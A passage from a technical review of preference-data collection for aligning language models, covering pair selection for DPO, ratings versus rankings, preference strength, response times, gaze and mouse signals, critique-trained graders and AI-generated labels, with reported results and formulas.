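The selection rules are close to opposites. A large predicted gap usually means that the policy already ranks the pair confidently. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the policy's current margin in favour of the response that the judge preferred. With a predicted gap of 4, the update has 1.8% of its maximum strength if the judge agrees with the policy and 98% if the judge disagrees. Selecting for large gaps therefore finds either serious mistakes or pairs from which the policy can learn little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, make a similar criticism of selection by a reward model's score gap, arguing that a clear gap has little value if the policy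 already favours the better response.

The null result therefore doesn't test the rule that Asghari and colleagues used. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one selection method, and suggest that random pairs are hard to improve on because a modern policy's own responses are already so informative. But selection did help Asghari and colleagues, who also drew their pairs from a modern policy's own responses.

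The lack of a separate reward model could matter just as much. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on the same prompts, using responses from 30 language models and preferences from an AI judge. Each set of selected pairs was used to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement in benchmark score over the starting model. The paper treats differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

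| Pairs selected | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that are both probably strong | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for DPO but at least as good for training a reward model. This suggests that choosing uncertain pairs works best when the labels train a reward model, which can then generalize to other responses. DPO trains directly on the text of each pair, so pairs in which one response is clearly better may be more useful to it.

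Choosing two strong responses to compare worked poorly for both purposes. This rule comes from research on minimising regret, the reward lost while learning. It found good responses, but the pairs had too little contrast to be useful for training.

The last row uses no judgements. It pairs responses from Qwen models of 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and assumes that the larger model's response is better. These pairs gave the best DPO result, so much of DPO's benefit from large gaps may come from the responses themselves, with little new information about what people want. The same pairs trained a poor reward model, which suggests that real judgements matter more for reward models.

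Melikidze and colleagues also saved labels by choosing pairs with large estimated reward gaps. DPO policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such comparisons outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Two differences may explain why Oh and colleagues reported a null result for a method that also sought large gaps. Melikidze and colleagues could pair responses from strong and weak models, while Oh and colleagues had to pair responses from a single policy. Melikidze and colleagues also estimated gaps with an ensemble of reward models instead of DPO's implicit reward, which tends to generalise less well to new wording.

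Even small policies can gain from selection. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) trained policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO and an ensemble of reward models. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are split, the method sends a pair of responses to the judge, but if they mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The policy learns from both kinds of label, while the ensemble learns only from the judge's so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

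| Policy | Online DPO: judge labels | Online DPO: win rate | AERO: judge labels | AERO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 64,000 | 8.8% | 27,300 | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64,000 | 12.9% | 31,500 | 15.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38,400 | 40.5% | 18,300 | 44.4% |

These are length-corrected win rates from AlpacaEval 2. To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal, Huang and Fayek also sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random. The random version did worse than the full method in all three pairs of runs with the smallest policy. Disagreement can therefore help with online DPO at about the scale Oh and colleagues studied, at least when a separate ensemble measures it.

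The selection rule and the reward model are therefore the most likely explanations for the conflict. Policy size is less likely to explain it alone. It is unclear how much the judge's quality matters, but weak judges can't account for the whole null result, because random pairs won with every GPT-5 judge. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. A direct test would run the 100-member ensemble and the largest-gap rule in the same online loop, with the same policy and judge, and then repeat both without a separate reward model.

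### Ranking a small set of responses

Choosing which pairs to compare can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed when there are few items to rank. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with hidden scores and compared ways of recovering the scores from noisy choices. Judges could declare a tie, which happened up to a third of the time when two items were equally good.

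Their best method adapts the Swiss tournament from chess, in which players meet opponents with similar results. Each round pairs items with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins, and drops pairs whose outcome is predictable. The method took about 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Since 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, 17,500 comparisons is an average of more than three per pair.

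Part of the saving depends on good early estimates. With about 550 comparisons, switching from random rounds to a Swiss tournament did worse than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The full tournament methods did better, but they require several rounds, and annotators may have to wait for new pairs between rounds. With random selection, developers can prepare every pair in advance.

These results don't transfer directly to training a language model. With 2,500 comparisons, each item in the simulation appears about 50 times, but most preference datasets contain a response only once or a few times. The simulation also had no language model or human judges. Its method is better suited to ranking a fixed set, such as when a developer is deciding which of several saved versions of a policy to keep.

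### Do uncertain pairs produce worse labels?

Selection rules often pick pairs that are hard for a model to rank, and people may find the same pairs hard. *Hybrid-MST* (2018), which presents a method for choosing comparisons in tasks such as rating image quality, notes that close pairs appear more useful than distant ones, but that selection must also allow for annotators who answer carelessly or choose the wrong item.

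After the repeat study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers considered "slightly better" choices too inconsistent and tested their models only on clear preferences. A developer who selected near-ties would collect more of these "slightly better" labels.

*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, provides similar evidence. An automated judge matched people's choices in 72.4% of the comparisons where people had a clear preference. When the judge's two scores were less than 2 points apart, it matched only 46.7%, about what guessing would achieve. People may have chosen almost at random on these pairs, or they may have seen real differences that the judge missed. More labels would be largely wasted in the first case but especially valuable in the second.

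Disagreement within an ensemble is a better guide than a near-tie, but it measures only uncertainty in the reward models, not errors by the judges. If judges choose the wrong response 30% of the time on the pair with predictions of 90% and 10%, a label supplies only 0.08 bits instead of 0.53. On a second pair, the members predict 80% and 20% but judges are wrong only 5% of the time, so a label supplies 0.22 bits. A rule based on disagreement alone would choose the first pair, even though a label on the second supplies nearly three times as much information.

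Hidden differences, such as the dangerous dose, cause a more lasting problem. If judges split almost evenly, the ensemble's members gradually converge on scoring the answers about equally. Selection by disagreement then stops choosing these comparisons, which saves labels but leaves the mistake in the reward model.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek try to avoid ambiguous pairs by removing those on which the ensemble's members individually predict a nearly even split, with a cut-off corresponding to predictions between 29% and 71%. The filter helped only slightly, but their judge was a reward model that never made random errors, so there was little noise for the filter to remove. It might help more with human judges, but it could also remove close pairs that careful judges would have ranked correctly.

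Zhao and Jun provide the strongest evidence that difficult pairs are still worth labelling, because their rule outperformed random selection on real human choices. However, those choices came from an existing dataset, and the test trained only the last layer of a reward model. Asghari and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Singhal, Huang and Fayek all used models as judges. Developers could check whether people judge difficult pairs less reliably by asking two people to judge a small random sample of the selected pairs and comparing their agreement with that on ordinary pairs. If agreement fell from 73% to 60%, each label would carry about 0.15 bits instead of 0.36 under the simple model of judge errors used earlier. Each bit from the selected pairs would then have to be more than twice as useful for their labels to match the value of labels on ordinary pairs.

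## Asking people for more than a choice

Each choice between two responses supplies at most one bit of information, however carefully developers choose the pairs. Judges have already read both responses by the time they choose, so they could also score each one, say how strong their preference is, or explain it. Asking for this is worthwhile if the extra answer adds more than judging another pair would in the same time.

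| What the judge provides | Maximum information | Extra work beyond one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two responses | 1 bit | None |
| A choice, marked as slight or clear | 2 bits | One more click |
| Ratings of two responses from 1 to 7 | 5.6 bits | Keeping to a consistent standard |
| A ranking of four responses | 4.6 bits | Reading two more responses and sorting all four |
| A ranking of nine responses | 18.5 bits | Reading seven more responses and sorting all nine |
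| Response time, gaze or mouse movement | No fixed limit | None, apart from setting up a webcam for gaze |
| A written critique | No fixed limit | Writing it |

These maximums assume that all answers are equally likely and free of error. A rater who uses only 5 and 6 supplies at most one bit per rating, not 2.8.

### Ratings and rankings

Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that both responses are bad, but the judge needs a consistent idea of what a 5 means. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) call both ratings and rankings sparse feedback, in contrast to richer and more expensive formats. They tested whether ratings and rankings lead to the same preferences.

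Thirteen crowdworkers rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie. These preferences differed from the direct choices on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, its converted ratings differed from its direct choices on 58%.

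| Human judgements, share of all pairs | Chose first | Chose second | Called equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated first higher | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Rated second higher | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Rated equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% |

In about three-quarters of the human disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time.

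It is less clear that the format caused the disagreement, because different people gave the ratings and the choices. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth worker's choices matched the combined choices of the other three, and got 62.7%, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the ratings and the choices match 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the judge. But combined answers should be steadier than one worker's, so the format may still explain part of the disagreement. The workers' explanations suggest that it does. In one case, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people rating them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

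The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People judged the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When they rated responses, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who evaluates in only one format may therefore favour the method trained on that format.

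Converting ratings into pairs and pooling them with direct choices can add contradictions. In the human data, when one response was rated higher, people choosing directly preferred it 46% of the time, preferred the other response 24% of the time and called a tie 30% of the time. When the ratings were equal, people asked directly still picked a winner in two-thirds of pairs. The formats agreed more often when the ratings were further apart, so converting only pairs with large rating gaps would add fewer contradictions. It would be safer still to have the same people judge a few hundred pairs in both formats before pooling.

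### What a ranking of several responses is worth

A judge who ranks $K$ responses also orders every pair among them, so the ranking yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Four responses form six pairs, and judging each pair separately could produce 64 different sets of choices, but only 24 of those form a ranking. A judge who overlooks a false claim in one response may also misplace that response in up to $K-1$ pairs.

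The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, makes it possible to estimate the real value. It treats a ranking as a series of picks: the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each pick, a response with reward $r$ has a chance proportional to $e^r$. If the responses are equally good, a pick from $m$ of them carries Fisher information of $1-1/m$, summed over their rewards. An ordinary comparison carries $1/2$ by the same measure. A full ranking is therefore worth

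$$2\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)$$

independent comparisons. That is 3.8 for a ranking of four, which yields six pairs, and 12.3 for a ranking of nine, which yields 36. Ranking still saves reading, since twelve separate comparisons involve 24 responses instead of nine. The saving shrinks if judges have to keep rereading long responses to sort them.

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them, so one pass trained the model on it eight times. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as a single training example and averaging their losses:

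$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model now scores each response once per pass, which also reduces computation, because a ranking of nine needs nine scores instead of 72. Averaging gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses the judge ranked. This weighting is cautious, because a ranking of nine carries about three times as much information as a ranking of four. Bansal and colleagues also group their pairs by prompt.

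### Strength of preference

Judges can also say whether a preference is slight or clear. These ratings are somewhat informative, since people in the repeat study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept their clear preferences much more often than their slight ones. But the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use the ratings.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use strength by ranking comparisons instead of responses. They group comparisons whose strength signals mean roughly the same thing, such as those from one annotator, and order each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. Let $s_j$ be the reward model's margin in favour of the preferred response in comparison $j$. The loss for a group of $k$ comparisons is

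$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison that has a margin of zero and is ranked last. Including it pushes every real margin above zero, so the reward model learns the direction of each preference as well as its strength. With only one real comparison in the group, the loss reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

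Suppose an annotator has a clear preference in one pair and a slight preference in another. If the reward model gives them margins of 2 and 0.5, respectively, the loss is 0.78. If the margins are swapped, the loss is 1.93. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 either way, because the chosen responses win by the same two margins in both cases.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these stated strengths raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. One explanation is that people don't reliably report how strong their preferences are. The method also needs groups that contain both slight and clear preferences, and the two labels were unevenly distributed.

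Measuring strength by agreement among each pair's four annotators worked better. It raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary reward model with about 30% fewer pairs. But this requires several labels on every pair, and spreading those labels over different pairs would usually provide more information, so the saving is most useful to developers who already have repeated labels. Asking annotators to state the strength of their preference adds so little work that even a small gain could justify it.

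### Why a fast choice can signal a large gap

Recording response times takes no extra effort from judges. The usual theory connecting them to preferences is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that a judge's evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting towards the better response, at a speed equal to the reward gap. The judge chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at $a$ or $-a$, which usually happens sooner when the gap is large than when the responses are nearly tied.

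Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas for a reward gap $\Delta$:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\Delta}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

$T$ is the decision time, which averages $a^2$ when the gap is zero. Setting $a=1/2$ gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities used earlier.

| Reward gap | Judges who choose the better response | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
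|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

People choose almost the same way when the reward gap is 5 as when it is 4, but their average decision time is 18% shorter. Response times could therefore help most when preferences are one-sided. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error in estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are included.

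Response times can also help when judges differ. Suppose 70% of judges prefer response A by 1 point and 30% prefer response B by 5. A wins 51% of the choices, even though B's average reward is 0.8 points higher. The choices for B would tend to be faster, a sign of the stronger preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if every judge is anonymous and answers only once. Their proof assumes that all judges have the same boundary, the amount of evidence they need before choosing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably adapt to new judges from a few examples of their choices alone, but can if it also has their response times.

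Almost no tests have used language model responses. Sawarni and colleagues used simulated choices and response times, including for a dataset of generated images. Echenique and colleagues used synthetic data and an experiment on choices between payments at different times. They note that standard preference datasets don't record response times.

MultiPref is an exception, but Kaufmann and colleagues found no useful signal in its annotation times, even when they compared each annotator's times only with that same annotator's other times. Annotators also had to explain their choices and answer questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harm, so the recorded times included much more than the time spent choosing. Times from a simpler task might be more useful.

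Long responses would remain a problem. Two responses totaling 470 tokens take more than a minute to read, while the decision itself may take seconds, so small differences in reading speed could hide the effect of the reward gap. A fast choice may also mean that the judge skipped part of the text. If judges quickly choose the more fluent of two medical answers without checking the dose, their speed will count as evidence of a strong preference for that answer.

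### Gaze and mouse movements

Gaze and mouse movements show how someone read a response and how long they took. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers asked language models questions about topics they chose while a website tracked their mouse movements and, through a webcam, their gaze. The main test used 695 pairs of responses shown side by side.

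| Information used to predict the preferred response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the responses | 55.5% |
| All gaze, mouse and length features | 60.7% |
| Best 50 features | 64.2% |
| Best 50 features, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Best 50 features, without mouse | 60.9% |

People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data for long responses, partly because people had to scroll through them.

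The headline figure of 64.2% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best 50 features using all the data, including the pairs they later used to measure accuracy. The 60.7% figure avoids this problem and suggests an improvement of about 5 points over text alone.

A signal that predicts a choice 61% of the time supplies only about 0.03 bits about it by the earlier capacity formula, so roughly 30 such signals would carry as much information as one stated choice. Chang and colleagues report that only 1% to 3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, so a popular service could collect that many signals for each explicit response. Users would have to consent to having their mouse or eye movements tracked, which the researchers acknowledge is a privacy concern.

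The training results are harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models with a form of DPO, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the responses from 1 to 10. Preferences predicted without gaze raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for preferences predicted from text. The workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11, and the more accurate predictor that included gaze by only 0.19. Training on the stated choices used a slightly different loss because they came without a measure of confidence. Even so, more accurate preferences didn't reliably lead to better models, so the 0.35 gain may be partly due to chance or to the training method.

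This kind of predictor also can't replace a reward model. It can score a response only with data recorded while someone reads it, so it can't score the many new responses that a policy generates during reinforcement learning.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura et al., 2024) avoids that requirement by using a model to predict gaze from the text. It reports that adding the predicted features improved reward model accuracy by more than 10% on standard preference datasets. The features may contain useful general knowledge about how people read, but they add no new evidence about what the judges thought of a particular response.

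### A training loop built on critiques

People can explain their preference in a written critique. If every preferred summary is both longer and more accurate, the comment "the other one gets the date wrong" shows which difference mattered. They can also say how serious one fault is compared with another, which they can't do by only marking faulty passages.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, designed a training method for cases where an expert can judge responses well but has time for only a few. The reward model is a weak language model that writes an assessment of each response and then gives it a score. Training repeats four steps:

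1. The policy trains against the weak grader's scores.
2. Training stops when the expert's scores begin to fall, or after a set number of steps.
3. The expert writes critiques of fresh responses from the current policy and scores them.
4. The grader learns from this feedback, and training resumes.

In one task, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for proposed research on AI alignment. In both tasks, the grader started as a copy of the policy. The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

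To set an upper limit, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method recovered and how many fewer expert samples it used.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original weak grader | 8% | 39% |
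| Grader prompted with a rubric based on critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

### Prompting or fine-tuning the grader

In the prompting version, a strong model turned ten of the expert's assessments into a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. Ye and Benton generated 10 to 20 rubrics at a time and used the three whose scores best matched the expert's. They used most of the expert samples to choose rubrics and check for overoptimization, which left relatively few for teaching the grader.

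Rubrics helped Qwen3-8B in the first round but hardly at all after that. For Haiku 4.5, they did no better than the original grader, which was already fairly good. Examples of the expert's grading worked poorly when every prompt shared them. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35% for Qwen3-8B, with around 5,000 expert samples, but didn't help Haiku 4.5.

Fine-tuning changed the grader's parameters, so it could learn from thousands of critiques. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. It needed a large first batch because fine-tuning on only a few critiques reduced the grader's agreement with the expert. These graders were less prone to overoptimization, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for quality to fall.

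It was important to collect new critiques of the policy as it improved. When Ye and Benton restarted a Qwen3-8B policy from the beginning, the graders from the second and third rounds led to a full recovery, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not.

### Critiques compared with scores alone

Ye and Benton also trained a grader for stories on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many samples as the largest fine-tuning run. The policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update to the grader restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

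The two graders differed in more than the feedback they learned from. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the other wrote an assessment first, which may have made it more robust regardless of the critiques' content. But another result suggests that the content mattered. With the same amount of data, a grader that learned from the critiques without the expert's scores did as well as one that learned from both.

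The savings also depend on the baseline. Ye and Benton compared their method with having an expert score every response used in training, which ordinary RLHF avoids by training a reward model. Their score-only grader is closer to ordinary RLHF, but they didn't compare critiques with pairwise choices that took the same amount of expert time.

Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing which responses to critique. Selecting responses that the grader scored inconsistently, or those on which the grader and expert disagreed most, did not make the grader agree better with the expert than selecting at random. They tested this only for prompting, where a prompt contains just a few examples. Results varied more between prompts made from the same examples than between selection methods, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. Selection could still help when fine-tuning on thousands of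 critiques.

The biggest uncertainty is whether human experts could replace Claude Opus. Opus wrote long, detailed critiques of thousands of responses without getting tired, and its repeated scores for a story typically varied by only 4 to 5 points. Its style of reasoning may also be easier for another language model to imitate than a person's. Opus also scored the final policies, so the results show how well the method recovered Opus's preferences, not whether people would prefer the stories or plans. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

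Human critiques would also take a lot of time to collect. The smallest successful fine-tuning run for stories used roughly 7,500 critiques. At ten minutes each, that many would take people 1,250 hours to write. In the same time, judges could make 37,500 comparisons at two minutes each.

### Learning from human critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used human-written critiques from the preference dataset HelpSteer3. Their reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Training such a model only on its final choice can reward a bad critique, because the model can choose correctly half the time by guessing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique failed to match the human one well enough 26% of the time. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44%.

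Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for giving the right reasons:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda S & \text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

$S$ is 1 if the main points of the model's critique sufficiently match those of the human critique, and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Another language model extracts and compares the points. On 49 hand-checked examples, this comparison was right 86% of the time, while the same model was right only 49% of the time when it judged the critique without the human version.

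Most preference datasets don't include critiques, so another model learns to predict the bonus from examples that have them. It keeps learning during training because the reward model's critiques change. Adding the bonus only where human critiques were available gave worse results than using no critiques at all. As with ratings and rankings, pooling different kinds of feedback can make results worse if the training method treats them as equivalent.

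The 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained without the critique bonus. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores; the paper's summary lists 64.8% for the full method. When each reward model was used to train a policy, AI judges preferred the policy from the critique-trained model in 52.3% of comparisons and the other in 39.4%. The preferred policy's responses were shorter, so a preference for longer responses can't explain the difference.

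This is a cleaner test of critiques than Ye and Benton's comparison with scores, because both of its reward models generate text before choosing. The gain in accuracy is modest, but it comes from human critiques and carries over to datasets without such critiques.

Human critiques are not always reliable evidence of why someone made a choice. In Wu's experiment, people often explained choices they hadn't made. A reward model trained to match such explanations would learn to give plausible reasons instead of the real ones. Critiques are more trustworthy when they identify something others can check, such as a wrong date or a dangerous dose.

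## Extending human labels with AI labels

A language model can compare two responses in seconds and for much less money than a person. Developers with few human labels can therefore add AI labels, which are preference labels from a model, for the pairs that nobody has time to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does.

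Collecting more AI labels doesn't correct a difference between the model's choices and people's. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer in 60% of a certain kind of comparison, but a model picks it in 50%. A million AI labels would estimate the model's rate almost exactly, but that rate would still be 10 points below the human rate. A random sample of 24 human labels would estimate the human rate with a standard error of 10 points. AI labels are most useful where they match human labels, and developers need some human labels to find out where that is.

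### Judging from written principles

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a model chooses between the responses. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) prompts the judging model with a description of the task, the user's principles for judging and a few examples, then trains a reward model on its choices.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces RLAIF to Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, which trained a reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels altogether. On summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, their policies performed about as well as policies trained on human labels. RLAIF also improved on the supervised starting model when the model giving the labels was no larger than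 the policy, and even when the two were the same model, which suggests that a model can recognise better responses than it usually writes.

Lee and colleagues got even better results by dropping the reward model and having the judge score responses directly during training. Unlike a reward model trained on the starting policy's responses, a general-purpose judge doesn't become outdated as the policy changes. The drawback is that a large model must score every new response.

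### Spreading 2,000 labels over 60,000 prompts

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had the policy label its own responses instead of using a separate judge. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. They then ran three rounds of self-labelling, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

In each round, the policy writes two responses to every prompt, and the one with the higher implicit DPO reward becomes the preferred response. For example, if preference training has made response A three times as likely as before and response B only twice as likely, A is preferred. The policy then trains on these labels with DPO. Some labels will be wrong, so the loss treats the least confident 10% as only 90% certain.

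| Training | Labels from the dataset | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on the seed labels | 2,000 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Zephyr, trained on the whole dataset | About 60,000 | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Three rounds labelled by a separate reward model | 2,000 | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Three rounds of self-labelling | 2,000 | 21.1% | 15.4% |

These are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Self-labelling also trains on fresh responses from the current policy, so the comparison with Zephyr doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The separate reward model is a fairer comparison because it labelled fresh responses too. Without the adjustment for uncertain labels, self-labelling still had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for the separate reward model.

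Longer answers explain part of the gain. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the ordinary win rate was 25.4% with DPO on the seed labels and 34.8% with self-labelling. After correction for length, the rates were 24.2% and 25.0%.

The seed labels were probably not human either. Kim and colleagues describe them as human preferences, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites UltraFeedback as an example of data labelled by language models. The experiment shows that self-labelling can get good results from a small set of labels, but it doesn't test how well this works with the errors and disagreements in human judgements.

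### Making pairs without writing text

In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create synthetic pairs without generating any text. Their method, LENS, works on a language model's hidden representations of the responses in each labelled pair.

A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each representation into a few numbers (typically 16) and reconstruct it. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart. To make a synthetic pair, LENS adds random noise to the compressed versions of a preferred response and a rejected one, then decodes both. The new pair keeps the original label. A small reward model, which takes representations as input, trains on both the real and synthetic pairs.

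The noise must be small enough for the label to remain correct. Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reward gap in a synthetic pair is, with high probability, at least

$$\text{original gap} - O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) - O(\epsilon)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of compressed dimensions and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error. A clear preference can survive some noise, but the same noise could reverse a near-tie.

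The experiments began with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from either Anthropic's dialogue data or OpenAI's summarization data. Once the dataset had grown to eight times that size, only one pair in eight had a human label. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and a gold reward model scored its picks.

| Training data | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-labelled pairs | 1.43 | 0.78 |
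| Eight times as many, with noise added directly to the representations | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| Eight times as many, with new text, small reward model | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| Eight times as many, with new text, full fine-tuning | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Eight times as many, from LENS | 2.20 | 1.48 |

Generating the LENS pairs for dialogue took 12 minutes, while generating new text took 3.6 hours. The text methods scored lower than LENS even though they also used labels from an existing reward model, which gave them more information about quality.

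The synthetic pairs contain no new human judgements. They probably help by teaching the reward model to score similar responses similarly, which makes it less likely to overfit 1,000 examples. They would also tend to preserve any shortcut in the original pairs, such as a link between length and preference.

### Sending the right pairs to people

Developers can also have a model label most pairs and send people the ones it is likely to get wrong. This resembles active selection, except that the pairs people don't see still get AI labels.

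Xu and colleagues train a reward model on AI labels for every pair, then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. Suppose the AI judge chose response A. If the reward model scores A well above B, the label is probably right. If it scores them about equally, the label is doubtful. If it scores B far higher, the method reverses the label without human review. People judge the doubtful pairs, starting with those ranked closest to the reversed ones. Xu and colleagues then train the next reward model on the human corrections and the most trusted AI labels, and repeat the cycle.

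Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summarization data. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels outperformed policies trained on the fully human-labelled data. One possible reason is that the human labels contained errors, and the reward model helped filter out pairs that conflicted with the general pattern.

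Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate how much each human label would help. Like earlier work by Miranda and colleagues, they train a policy on selected human labels and AI labels for the remaining pairs. A small model predicts the probability $\hat p$ that a particular person prefers the first response. Three stronger models make the same prediction, and their average is $\mu$. The expected error of the small model's label is

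$$s = \mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat p^2 = (\hat p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

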